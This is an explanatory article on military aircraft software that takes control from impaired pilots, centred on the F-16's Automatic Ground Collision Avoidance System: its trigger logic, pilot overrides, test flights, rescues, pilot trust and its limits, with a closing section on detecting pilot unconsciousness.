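# When a military machine overrides its human operator: aircraft that take control from impaired pilots, and the meaning of human control

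## What it means for a machine to override its operator

Some military aircraft carry software that can take control from the pilot. In June 2020, the pilot of an F-22, an American stealth fighter, lost track of which way the aircraft was pointing while flying on instruments in poor visibility over Alaska. The jet rolled upside down and dived. The software took control and flew it out of the dive, and the recovery ended about 2,600 feet above the ground. Popular Science, which obtained the Air Force's summary of the event, reported in *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* that the pilot likely owes their life to the system.

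An override occurs when one party, human or machine, cancels or replaces the other's command. Over Alaska, a machine overrode a human, and because it took control of the whole aircraft, this was also a takeover. Hundreds of fighters now carry such software, and designers are working on systems that would act on signs that the pilot is unconscious or inattentive. These systems save lives, but they are in some tension with the widely held principle that humans must stay in control of weapons, because a fighter is a weapon and its pilot is the human who is supposed to control it.

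### Two directions of override

Most of the debate on autonomous weapons concerns a human who stops a machine, such as a supervisor who cancels a strike on seeing that the weapon is about to hit the wrong target. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, a study of American policy on weapons and driverless vehicles, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) class this power as "direct control" and give the example of an operator's ability to override the machine's decision. They distinguish it from "indirect control", the trust that people can place in a system's performance.

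When a machine stops or replaces a human, the roles are reversed, with the human as the likely source of the fatal error and the machine as the safeguard. The same cockpit can let the pilot override the machine and the machine override the pilot, but each override weakens the other, and no design entirely avoids this trade-off. A confused pilot who can always cancel the machine's command can cancel the rescue, but if the pilot cannot cancel it, a machine acting on a faulty sensor can fly a sound aircraft into the ground despite an alert pilot's attempts to stop it.

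### Limiting, taking over, vetoing, attacking

Machine overrides differ greatly in what they do, and the mildest only limits a command. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to a computer, which moves the control surfaces. If the pilot pulls so hard that the wings would meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, the computer delivers less than the pilot asked for. Rafael Ichaso, a Spanish fighter pilot writing in the Joint Air Power Competence Centre's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), cites these limits, which pilots have lived with for decades, as a precedent for software that takes command when survival requires it.

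In a takeover, the machine goes further and replaces the pilot's commands with its own, for seconds or for the rest of the flight. A veto only blocks an action. For example, a gunner orders a shot, and the weapon withholds it because the target does not match what its sensors register. A machine could also begin an attack that its operator has not ordered. Ichaso points out that the manoeuvre that wins a dogfight may knock out the pilot while the software keeps working. He asks whether the aircraft should then use its weapons by itself, but leaves the question open.

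Beginning an attack differs in kind from the other ways a machine can override its operator, because of whose wishes the machine carries out and who bears the harm. A mistaken takeover can also kill a crew, and a mistaken veto can leave soldiers without the fire support they called for. A pilot in an unintended dive wants to live, so software that pulls up does what the pilot would do if able. But a pilot's unconsciousness is no evidence that the pilot wants to kill anyone in particular. The people an attack would kill are outside the aircraft and had no say in fitting it with the software. A missile strike also can't be undone, whereas a pilot can resume control after a pull-up.

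A serious objection is that a pilot who chose the target before passing out has arguably made the decision already, and the machine would only carry it out. Whether this objection holds depends on how long a decision stays valid once the pilot can no longer revise it.

### Terms from the weapons debate

The critical functions of a weapon are selecting a target and applying force to it. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, performs both without further human action. The US Department of Defense has used much the same definition since its 2012 directive. The software that saved the F-22 also acts without anyone's approval, but it does not meet the definition because it does not select or attack targets.

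A human in the loop must approve each attack before the weapon carries it out. A human on the loop supervises a weapon that attacks without such approval, and can stop it. Neither position guarantees much human control by itself. Firlej and Taeihagh quote an American delegation's observation to the international expert group on autonomous weapons that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve each recommended strike exercises little or no judgment.

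Calling a whole weapon "autonomous" also obscures which of its functions work without a human. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility, any of which may be autonomous while the others are not. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers by itself, but a person picks its target. It is therefore more useful to ask what authority a system has, meaning which commands it may give and how large they may be. A ground collision avoidance system has authority over the flight path for a few seconds. An aircraft that kept fighting while its pilot was unconscious would have authority over its weapons as well.

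Meaningful human control is the standard that humans must have enough understanding, time and power over a weapon to be accountable for what it does. Its meaning is disputed, and in its 2012 directive the United States avoids the word "control" and calls instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

### How fighter pilots become impaired

Impairment means any state in which an operator cannot do the task safely. In fighters it often ends in controlled flight into terrain, a crash in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes are the most common cause of fighter losses and deaths, according to Wetsig in *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, a news release from the Air Force Research Laboratory. Ground collisions account for roughly half of all F-16 losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths.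 Wetsig attributes these crashes to loss of consciousness, disorientation, fixation on a target, distraction and task overload. Lack of oxygen is another cause.

Hard turns can cause G-LOC, a loss of consciousness from high acceleration. In a 5-G turn, the pilot's blood weighs five times as much as normal. It pools in the legs and abdomen, so less of it returns to the heart, the heart pumps less, and the brain runs short of oxygen (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *From G tolerance to physiological state monitoring*). Without protection, many people cannot keep enough blood flowing to the brain above about 4 to 5 G (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation*). Pilots therefore wear a suit that squeezes the lower body, and they tense their muscles and control their breathing through the turn.

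Pilots can get a warning when their vision dims and loses colour (grey-out), then fails completely while they are still conscious (black-out). But when the acceleration builds quickly, the body has little time to compensate and the pilot has little time to react. Chan and colleagues cite findings that performance may start to fall about seven seconds before the pilot passes out and stays degraded for an average of 56 seconds afterwards, so a pilot who has woken up may not be fit to fly. Two F-16 pilots who passed out over Nevada in 2020 woke while the software was already pulling up, and both helped with the recovery. The Air Force Safety Center said their own actions would have come too late, according to Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*. The same software rescued a student pilot in 2016. In an account from Edwards AFB, he recalled that when he woke,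 it seemed to him he had not moved at all.

Impaired consciousness under high G is not rare among military aircrew. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of 403 British military pilots in which 21.6 percent reported at least one episode of altered consciousness under G. Wang and colleagues cite another, of 809 Royal Air Force aircrew, in which 14.8 percent reported a history of G-induced loss of consciousness (G-LOC). Both surveys include only what respondents remembered and admitted to, and high G may itself impair memory, so the true shares could well be higher.

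A pilot with spatial disorientation is awake but misperceives the aircraft's attitude (the way it is tilted), position or motion. The inner ear senses changes in rotation, and in a long, gentle bank it gets used to the movement, so the tilted aircraft feels level. It also cannot fully distinguish gravity from acceleration. The instruments give correct information, but the pilot has to look at them and trust them over what the body feels.

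Specialists distinguish three kinds of spatial disorientation: unrecognised, recognised, and incapacitating, in which the pilot knows something is wrong but cannot act on it. *Findings from interviews on spatial disorientation* (Dixon, Clark and Endsley, 2026) cites an estimate that 85 percent of disorientation accidents involve the unrecognised kind. The 13 pilots interviewed thought that an episode typically goes unnoticed for one to fifteen seconds. At the Alaska F-22's speed of some 600 miles an hour, an aircraft travels two and a half miles in fifteen seconds. Only surviving pilots could be interviewed, so their estimates may not hold for fatal cases. Training has not solved the problem, as Dixon and colleagues note that accident rates from disorientation have not trended downward in four decades.

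The number of deaths disorientation causes is less certain. Chan and colleagues attribute 20 to 38 percent of fatal military accidents worldwide to it. Such a wide range is unsurprising because investigators often have to use the weather and the manoeuvre to infer what a dead pilot perceived. *Orientation and disorientation in aviation* points out this weakness in accident surveys generally.

Lack of oxygen is harder to notice. Chan and colleagues report that a moderate shortage harms vigilance and coordination before higher reasoning, so a pilot may still think fairly clearly while missing the signs of a threat. Pilots are trained to recognise their own symptoms, but the shortage also makes them worse at judging their condition, and the symptoms do not always match the checklist. The US F/A-18 fleet alone has reported more than 603 "unexplained physiological episodes", which probably result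 from a combination of small stresses on breathing.

These causes overlap. When an F-22 crashed in Alaska in November 2010, a leak of hot engine air had cut power to several systems, including the pilot's oxygen supply. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that investigators still attributed the crash to the pilot's failure to recover from a dive in time, which they traced to a breakdown of visual scan, unrecognised disorientation and "channelized attention".

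Investigators use the term "channelized attention" for fixation, in which a pilot focuses on one thing and stops flying the aircraft. Pilots in this state have trouble noticing that they are fixated because their attention is elsewhere. In March 2021 an F-22 pilot practising a dogfight over the Pacific lost sight of the other jet and, while looking for it, flew into a steep dive at about 800 miles an hour. The software took over at 4,520 feet, and the jet came within 1,730 feet of the water. The Air Force counts this as a rescue, but Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the software, does not, citing a separate Defense Department review.

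Pilots can feel task overload more easily, but it is almost as hard for them to judge. They tend to miss its effect on their performance because an overloaded pilot often protects the main task and neglects secondary ones, so the flying still looks good. Chan and colleagues cite research in which military personnel rated their own situational awareness as adequate after their measured performance had dropped.

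A warning is enough for some of these pilots. In December 2016, a disoriented F-22 pilot over the Gulf of Mexico was descending at 9,400 feet a minute when an alarm sounded. The pilot recovered the aircraft by hand at 1,430 feet. The same alarm would not have helped the unconscious pilots over Nevada. The basic case for letting a machine take over without the pilot's permission is that the pilots who need it most cannot respond.

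### Four questions for every override

The basic case does not settle how such a machine should work. Four questions apply to all of them, in the air or elsewhere.

1. What triggers the override? A machine can monitor the vehicle or the person. The F-22's software monitors the flight path, and it would have pulled up over Alaska whatever the pilot's state of mind. A system that infers the operator's condition can get it wrong. Garmin Autoland, which lands civil aircraft, made its first real emergency landing in December 2025, after a cabin lost pressure, and its automated messages reported an incapacitated pilot. The crew were conscious and had chosen to let it land, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*. Triggers can also fire too late, or produce a nuisance activation, a takeover that the pilot judges too early or unneeded.

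2. What may the machine then do? This is the question of authority. A brief pull-up needs little of it. A pilot who stays unconscious needs an aircraft that can fly on, and perhaps land, and every added power is one that the machine can misuse on a false alarm.

3. How does the human regain control? The F-16's system returns the aircraft to the pilot once it is on a safe path, as Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, describes. But a pilot who has just woken from G-LOC may be confused for the better part of a minute, so a prompt hand-back can give the aircraft to someone not yet fit to fly it. A late one keeps a capable pilot from the controls.

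4. Who answers for errors? Ichaso considers the pilot, who may have had no chance to intervene, and the programmer, and concludes in the Joint Air Power Competence Centre article that responsibility would most probably fall on the commander who ordered the mission. Blaming the pilot is hardest to defend where the machine took over precisely because the pilot could not act.

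## The ground collision system that takes over a fighter aircraft

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot. It rescued the two unconscious pilots over Nevada. American engineers began work on it in 1984, and the US Air Force put it into service in 2014.

Before that, fighters relied on warnings. A Pentagon safety council studied the accident figures in 2005 and 2006 and found that the rate of controlled flight into terrain had not changed, although the services had added numerous ground warning systems. Niedober, Ho and colleagues explain in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* that the warnings sounded too often, so pilots switched them off. A pilot who heard a real warning could misread it or make the wrong escape manoeuvre,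 and an unconscious pilot could not respond at all. The council concluded that the fighter fleet could meet the Defense Secretary's target of halving accidents only with automatic recovery.

### How the software decides to take over

The software first locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, a stored grid of ground heights. It gets the aircraft's position from GPS and the inertial navigation system, which calculates movement from accelerations and turns. The 1984 version had no map and used a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly below and so gives little warning of a mountainside ahead.

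Next, the software calculates the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, rather than simply extending the current dive in a straight line. Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, divides this path into a short delay, the escape manoeuvre and the climb that follows. The calculation includes the aircraft's weight, the weapons it carries and its available thrust, because a fighter loaded with bombs and fuel pulls up more slowly than an empty one.

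The software then builds a two-dimensional profile of the terrain. It collects map heights from a fan-shaped or circular area around the projected path, sorts them by distance, and keeps only the highest point in each distance band. This simplification is cautious because it treats a peak somewhat to one side as if it lay straight ahead.

Finally, the software continuously compares the projected path with the silhouette. The autopilot takes over only at the instant the two touch. According to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, it then rolls the aircraft until the wings are level and pulls up at 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Pilots get some warning on the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of them. Two arrowheads appear at its sides and move towards each other, and the takeover begins when their points meet.

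The manoeuvre is violent. *Ground Collision Avoidance System* describes an Aviation Week journalist's flight in a prototype in 1998. If the F-16 was upside down, the autopilot first pushed the nose towards the sky, which threw the crew against their straps, and then rolled the aircraft at 180 degrees a second. During one recovery a data cartridge broke out of its case, struck the canopy and slammed onto a panel between the two cockpits. Skoog, who directed the tests, told the journalist that pilots would bang their heads but that there was no reason to be delicate. Once the flight path pointed above the terrain, the autopilot released the controls and an automated voice said "You got it!"

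The software does not check the pilot's condition at any step. It performs the same pull-up at the same moment whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented, or alert but has misjudged a dive. An observer may be unable to tell these cases apart too. When the software recovered a trainee's F-16 in 2016, his instructor, watching from another jet, did not know at first whether the trainee had woken up and recovered by himself. The instructor found out from the head-up display recording after landing.

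Because the software does not try to infer the pilot's condition, it avoids the errors of systems that do, but it must also act late. A pilot attacking a ground target dives toward the ground on purpose, and until the last moment that dive looks the same as a fatal one.

### Why preventing the crash ranks last

The designers gave Auto GCAS three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede, and avoid collision. Shapiro explains that "do no harm" means the software must not make the aircraft go out of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or put either in danger, while "do not impede" means pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and fly in close formation without interference. Skoog words the first rule more strictly, permitting a manoeuvre only when it is reasonably certain not to make the situation worse.

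The system's design paper, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, gives preventing nuisances, such as unneeded pull-ups, a higher priority than recovering the aircraft. The system is switched on for every flight but needed on very few. In the 1990s the US Air Force lost four or five aircraft a year to controlled flight into terrain. On nearly all other flights, the software would have had no useful action to take. An unneeded pull-up in close formation could kill pilots who were never in danger. Pilots who experience unneeded pull-ups will also switch the system off, and then it cannot save them.

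The drawback of this order is that the rules require the software to leave the controls alone when its data are doubtful, and some of the aircraft it leaves alone may really be about to crash.

### The 1.5-second limit

The engineers had to know when pilots would consider a takeover premature, so that the system wouldn't interfere with their flying. In 1997 they ran test flights to find out, with Sweden as a partner. The Swedish air force routinely flew at 100 feet over mountains, and its rate of ground collisions was about twice the American rate, so it had reason to want a system that would protect pilots without interfering.

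In these tests, pilots flew at the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up by hand when they were no longer comfortable waiting. They then rated their anxiety at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Niedober and colleagues report that pilots accepted an escape manoeuvre only if it was aggressive, meaning that it used much of the aircraft's ability to turn, and did not start too early. They also report that a single equation could approximate "too early" for all aircraft as more than 1.5 seconds before the last point at which an aggressive recovery would still just miss the ground.

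Sources differ on how the software uses this figure. Koltai, Ho and colleagues write in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that the recovery starts when 1.5 seconds remain. Niedober and colleagues write that the software starts the recovery somewhat before the last possible moment to allow for errors in the map, the aircraft's measured position and the model of the recovery, and that these allowances must total no more than 1.5 seconds. Their account seems better because it matches Skoog's plan for the later flight tests, which were meant to measure how much the navigation, the terrain data and the autopilot each contributed to the total error.

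In a simplified example, an F-16 with its wings level dives at 30 degrees towards flat ground at a constant 231 metres a second, or about 450 knots, and its pull-up reaches the full 5 g instantly. Roughly 1 g of the pull only counters gravity, so about 4 g bends the path upwards, and the aircraft follows an arc with a radius of 231² ÷ (4 × 9.81), or about 1,360 metres. Levelling out from 30 degrees then uses 1,360 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 180 metres of height. If the pull-up starts any lower, the aircraft hits the ground.

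Before the pull-up starts, the aircraft is descending at 231 × sin 30°, or about 115 metres a second, so it loses about 173 metres in 1.5 seconds. The system must therefore take over below about 350 metres, or the pilot would find it premature, and above 180 metres, or it would be too late.

A real recovery needs more height than this. On the 1998 prototype, the pull built up at about 4 g a second, so it took about a second to reach full strength. If the aircraft was upside down, it also needed a second to roll upright, during which it would lose another 115 metres in this dive. Both delays raise the last possible recovery point, and the 1.5 seconds are counted back from that higher point.

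Time is a better way to define a premature takeover than height above the ground, which earlier designers had tried. At the same speed, an aircraft loses only 30 metres of height in 1.5 seconds of a 5-degree dive, but almost 350 metres in a vertical one. A fixed height that gave enough room in a steep dive would cause constant takeovers in low-level flight.

### How the pilot can override the software

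Pilots can override Auto GCAS after it takes control. Pilots on the 1998 programme insisted on final authority over their aircraft, and the test team at first let them override the autopilot freely during a recovery. The team changed its mind when some test recoveries lost hundreds of extra feet of altitude because the pilot had moved the controls the wrong way for as little as 0.3 seconds.

The team then blocked the pilot's roll and yaw commands during the recovery. The pilot could still pull harder, and could cancel the recovery by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the stick or by pushing the stick forward with 19 pounds of force. This stops small, confused movements from spoiling a recovery while still letting the pilot cancel it deliberately. It offers less protection when a disoriented pilot pushes hard.

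Pilots can also switch the system off, as Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) note in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*. The prototype went to standby automatically when the pilot lowered the landing gear, selected alternate flaps or opened the air refuelling door. Lowering the gear had this effect because a pilot who is landing approaches the ground deliberately.

The pilot can also request a recovery through the Pilot Activated Recovery System, which performs much the same manoeuvre. It suits pilots who recognise that they are disoriented and no longer trust themselves to tell which way is up. These pilots are a minority of disorientation cases, so the automatic trigger is still necessary.

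### Test flights and rescues

The Air Force Research Laboratory finished its flight tests in 2010, after 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights. According to Shapiro, none of the recoveries failed. Under Skoog's test plan, engineers simulated each run toward the ground beforehand. The first runs left at least four seconds to spare, and the crews then worked down to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if they reached the limit of their comfort.

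This is strong evidence that the software works as its designers intended. But 1,670 successes without a failure are still statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about one in 560, and that limit applies only if ordinary flying resembles the tests. The tests differed in important ways, because the crews were alert, they had chosen the terrain, and a control room on the ground could order them to abort.

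The rescue that did most for the system's reputation came on 5 May 2016. A foreign trainee with the call sign Ocho was practising combat manoeuvres over the American Southwest and pulled more than 8 g in a turn. He normally got tunnel vision before he was in trouble, but he told Thuloweit that this time he had no warning before he passed out. His F-16 fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Shapiro writes that the trainee was less than four seconds from death when the software rolled the jet upright and pulled up. Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, counts this as the fourth confirmed rescue since the system entered service.

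The 1998 demonstration flight had rehearsed such a case. The test pilot banked to 120 degrees at 20,250 feet, began a 5 g turn and then relaxed his grip, as an unconscious pilot would. By about 12,200 feet the aircraft was pointing 55 degrees below the horizon at 530 knots, even with the engine at idle and the speed brakes out. The software took over at that point, and the aircraft bottomed out 280 feet above an artificial floor that the crew had set for safety.

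Ocho woke during the recovery and began to pull up himself. AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* quotes him as thinking he was waking up in his own bed, and reports that he needed perhaps 30 seconds to bring the aircraft under control. The system does not allow for this delay, because it returns control based on the terrain alone. It would have handed the aircraft back even if he had stayed unconscious. Because it keeps checking the path after a recovery, it could then have rescued him again from the next dive. The 1998 prototype once performed two pull-ups within seconds of each other when one peak stood behind another.

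Counts of the rescues differ slightly. In December 2026, Lockheed Martin, the F-16's manufacturer, credited the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014, but it is undated and may be older. Both organisations helped develop the system and have an interest in reporting a high number.

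Every such count also depends on a judgement about what would have happened without the takeover, since a pilot who was awake might have pulled up at the last instant. The late trigger makes this less likely. Pilots in the tests had normally pulled up by the time the software would act, so a pilot who has still done nothing by then is probably in serious trouble. In 2016 the Air Force predicted that the system would save ten lives and at least 14 aircraft over the remaining service life of its F-16s. If Lockheed Martin's count is right, the system has already saved more than ten lives.

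The 98 percent figure often given for the system needs more caution. Lyons and colleagues describe a design aim of preventing up to 98 percent of the ground collisions in past accident records, but AFRL states on its page that the system can prevent 98 percent of them. The number of rescues alone cannot confirm AFRL's claim, because calculating the real success rate also requires the number of aircraft that crashed with the system fitted and switched on.

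### How pilots came to accept it

Some officers opposed the system for years. Koltai and colleagues heard in interviews that some in the Air Force believed ground collisions weed out weak pilots, so good pilots don't need the system. Funding was another obstacle, because combat equipment tends to get money before safety equipment. The programme's supporters therefore presented Auto GCAS as both combat and safety equipment.

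Flawed statistics also held the programme back. Shapiro reports that it had already stopped because of accident data when Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed it in 2003. Mapes found that the earlier analysis had not related accidents to hours flown. When he included the hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure. Two years before his review, a pilot from the squadron that later tested the production system had died with a photographer when their F-16 hit the ground. The aircraft did not have Auto GCAS, which the squadron's commander later said could have saved them.

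Researchers began to study pilots' trust in the system before it entered service. Koltai and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots who had each flown with Auto GCAS at least once. The pilots rated how much automation they would accept on a ten-level scale, from a human doing all the work to a computer deciding everything, including whether to inform the human. Nearly two-thirds chose level seven, where the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did, which is a high level for people trained to be self-reliant. The pilots with the least experience of the system gave the lowest ratings.

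Lyons and colleagues, who report on the same project, found that the absence of false alarms mattered most to the test pilots. It also helped that the recovery was the one they would have flown themselves, and that the arrowheads showed them when to expect it. However, the pilots had worked on the system's development, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the answers too favourable. Many of the pilots also described Auto GCAS as good for their colleagues without mentioning any benefit to themselves.

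In a larger study from 2015 to 2018, researchers surveyed and interviewed about 500 F-16 pilots from ordinary squadrons in three yearly rounds. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises the results.

| Year of study | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Had experienced an activation | Trust in the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | about 12% | Varied widely, moderate at best |
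| 2 | 100 | 131 | about 20% | Moderate to high |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | about 34% | Very high |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, early errors had made them uncertain of it, and some units flew with it switched off. Opinion shifted in the second year, and Lyons names the video of the 2016 rescue as the tipping point. Commanders had also begun instructing pilots to use the pilot-activated recovery in training, so that they learned the manoeuvre before the system first performed it automatically. By the third year the system was part of the pilots' curriculum.

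The field study suggests that pilot opinion took at least a year and a dramatic video to reverse, but in Space Daily's *NASA-Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot In Fourth Confirmed Rescue*, Skoog says that it reversed completely within weeks of the system's introduction. The study's figures are limited because the number of pilots surveyed fell by almost half, and those who kept answering may have liked the system more than those who did not. The laboratory that ran the study had also led the system's development. Still, the study recorded the early distrust and a new kind of nuisance activation that worried pilots in the second year, which makes its later findings easier to believe.

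### Whether pilots will take more risks

Pilots who expect the system to save them may fly closer to danger. Auto GCAS is not meant to change how pilots fly, but three of the 15 test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that it would. One admitted he was more comfortable flying lower with the system on. Over-trust is a particular concern in fighter squadrons, where pilots compete to use every advantage the aircraft offers.

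Much of the worry is about the arrowheads. They give a pilot time to pull up before the software does, but they also show how close the aircraft is to the last safe moment, so a pilot could use them as a gauge and fly down to the limit. The test pilots disagreed on whether the arrowheads should appear by default. Most of those who test new systems in development wanted them off, while most of those who test whether equipment is ready for operations wanted them on.

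Later practice shows that the concern had some basis. By the third year of the field study, pilots were using the arrowheads in strafing, in which an aircraft dives at a ground target and fires its gun. Strafing has always been dangerous, and a cue to pull out may well make it safer. But the arrowheads are then part of how pilots attack, as well as a warning of a takeover. The danger is that pilots will come to depend on a limit that the software does not guarantee, because it is designed not to intervene when its data are doubtful.

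Nobody has shown that Auto GCAS has caused a crash in this way. Interviews cannot settle the question, because pilots may not notice a gradual change in their own flying. Koltai and colleagues propose a better test, which would compare how low two groups of pilots fly in a simulator, one with the arrowheads and one without.

### Other air forces and the loss of a Taiwanese F-16

The system has spread beyond the American F-16. The F-35 received it in 2019, seven years earlier than planned, according to Fliegerweb's *Auto-GCAS für F-35*. In December 2026 Lockheed Martin announced a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to install the system on Israel's F-16s, and said installation would begin soon.

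Auto GCAS is hard to add to older aircraft, as Taiwan has found. Its air force flies 139 F-16Vs, which are 1990s jets with new radar and cockpits but still have analogue flight controls that cannot run the software. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* explains that each jet needs new wiring, structural work and a special flight control computer. Taiwan completed its main upgrade of these jets in 2023 without Auto GCAS, although a 2021 American contract had provided for it. Taiwan has also bought 66 F-16s with the system installed.

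On 6 January 2026 one of the unconverted jets disappeared off Taiwan's east coast during a night training flight. Its pilot, Captain Hsin Po-yi, had reported a mission computer failure that left him unable to see his flight path or altitude. He tried to keep formation with another aircraft by sight, lost it in cloud and became disoriented. He radioed that he was ejecting, but searchers never found him.

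The loss put the government under pressure to install the system quickly. Two days later the defence minister promised that all F-16Vs would have it by 2027 (Chin, *All F-16s to get ground collision avoidance systems*, 2026). By May the target had slipped to the end of 2028, and the air force planned to begin software updates in July and hardware changes in September (Taipei Times, *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July*, 2026). The United States released new flight control software for testing in July. Liberty Times' *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) adds that Taiwan had written to the US Air Force's chief of staff asking him to speed up the work.

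It is uncertain whether Auto GCAS would have saved Hsin. It would not have directly addressed a failure of the navigation system, as the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, concluded in July, according to Focus Taiwan's *Control Yuan orders Air Force to make changes after fatal F-16V crash*. But Hsin crashed because he was disoriented, and disorientation is one of the main things Auto GCAS protects against. The answer depends on whether his aircraft still had accurate position data when he lost control. The analysis of its flight recorder was not yet complete when the watchdog reported.

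### Crashes that the system may not prevent

Before Auto GCAS entered service, rumours spread among pilots that it did not work. Koltai and colleagues found that none of the crashed aircraft had carried it. F-16s have continued to crash since then. Three of these accidents help explain the system's limits, although none is a confirmed case of a working Auto GCAS failing to act.

In April 2018 Major Stephen Del Bagno of the Thunderbirds, the US Air Force's display team, died while practising a routine in Nevada. Air Combat Command reported that he flew upside down for about 22 seconds, some 5,500 feet above the ground, and then began a descending half-loop. The sudden change from negative to strongly positive g knocked him out. Air Force Times' *Thunderbirds pilot killed in crash lost consciousness in high-G maneuver* (2018) reports that he was incapacitated for about five seconds and began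 to recover the aircraft about one second before impact. That was too late, because even in the moderate dive worked out above, the last possible pull-up starts about 1.6 seconds before the aircraft would hit the ground. Auto GCAS is meant to prevent this kind of accident.

The other two accidents point to a more awkward problem, because both involved navigation failures. In December 2020, an F-16 pilot over Michigan lost the GPS signal shortly after taking off at night. While realigning the inertial navigation system in flight, the pilot flew into cloud and lost sight of the accompanying jet. The aircraft went into an extreme dive at up to 600 knots and hit a forest. The U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) attributes the crash to spatial disorientation, with fixation and the degraded GPS as contributing factors. Three years later,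 an F-16 flying from Kunsan in South Korea lost both its main and backup navigation systems in bad weather, and crashed after the pilot ejected safely. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024) reports that investigators blamed the crash mainly on the navigation failure.

In both accidents, as in Taiwan, a navigation fault came first and the pilot was in cloud or bad weather soon afterwards. Auto GCAS uses navigation data to place the aircraft on its map. If the data are wrong, a takeover could fly a safe aircraft into a mountain, so the software monitors its inputs and does not take over when they fail. A single fault can therefore mislead the pilot and disable the rescue system at the same time. The system has some backup. When the prototype lost its radar altimeter reading during the 1998 flight, as it did whenever the aircraft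 was upside down, it continued with altitude from the inertial system. That protects against losing one source, but at Kunsan the backup failed too.

Even when it is working properly, the system may not save the aircraft. It does nothing if the pilot has switched it off, and it stops if the pilot cancels the recovery. A straight pull-up cannot clear some obstacles, such as the end wall of a narrow canyon. A climb also needs speed. When the prototype was too slow to climb properly, an automated voice called out "Power! Power!" to make the pilot push the throttle forward, which an unconscious pilot cannot do.

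## Detecting that a pilot is unconscious or unable to fly

Auto GCAS acts only when the ground is close because it monitors only the flight path. A system that recognised an unconscious pilot could take over thousands of feet higher and keep control until the pilot was fit to fly. Engineers have worked on such systems for fighters since the 1980s, but little of this work has entered service. According to AFRL's *Integrated Cockpit Sensing System* (2024), no fielded cockpit sensing equipment could yet help explain afterwards what had happened to a pilot. The best-known working system, Garmin Autoland, is for civil aircraft.

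### Signs of incapacity

The easiest sign to detect is that the pilot has stopped moving the controls. A flight computer that already reads the stick and pedals can time how long they have been still. In South Korean centrifuge training, described in *Physical Condition Does Not Affect Gravity-Induced Loss of Consciousness*, trainees who let go of the stick counted as unconscious. That is a reasonable rule for a 15-second run at 9 g. On a long flight with the autopilot on, a healthy pilot may not touch the controls for many minutes, so the timer would have to be set too long to be useful against G-LOC.

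Prompting the pilot to respond can distinguish an idle pilot from an unconscious one. However, waiting for a reply takes seconds, and a pilot who is busy or has missed the prompt looks the same as one who has passed out. Frequent prompts also annoy pilots.

Low cabin pressure is the earliest of these signs that a crew may lack oxygen, because a sensor can detect a leak before anyone is impaired. But it doesn't measure the pilot's condition, so it can wrongly suggest impairment when the crew are safely wearing oxygen masks. It also gives no information about G-LOC.

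At the moment of G-LOC, the muscles go slack and the head most often drops forward and to the side, as *The +Gz recovery of consciousness curve* (Whinnery, Forster and Rogers, 2014) describes from centrifuge videos. But pilots also move their heads a long way when they look down at a display or twist round to find an opponent. The face may be more informative. For *ADAPT* (2024), doctors each judged 20 centrifuge runs using only body signals such as heart activity, muscle activity and breathing. The exercise led the researchers to stress how much doctors depend on video.

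A light sensor on the finger or ear measures blood oxygen there, which suits the slow oxygen shortage that follows a cabin leak. G-LOC happens mainly because blood fails to reach the brain, so a near-infrared sensor on the forehead, which measures oxygenation at the front of the brain, suits it better. Chan and colleagues cite a study of 141 pilots in which this oxygenation was about 15 percent lower at the moment of G-LOC. The forehead sensor's signal lags behind the change in blood flow, and blood in the scalp or a slipping helmet can distort it.

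A drop in blood flow to the head should give the earliest physiological warning, because the brain keeps working briefly on the oxygen it has. When researchers stopped the flow with a cuff around the neck, volunteers passed out after six to seven seconds on average. In rapid centrifuge runs above 5 g, the average was 9.7 seconds from the start of the acceleration (Whinnery and Forster, 2013, *The +Gz-induced loss of consciousness curve*).

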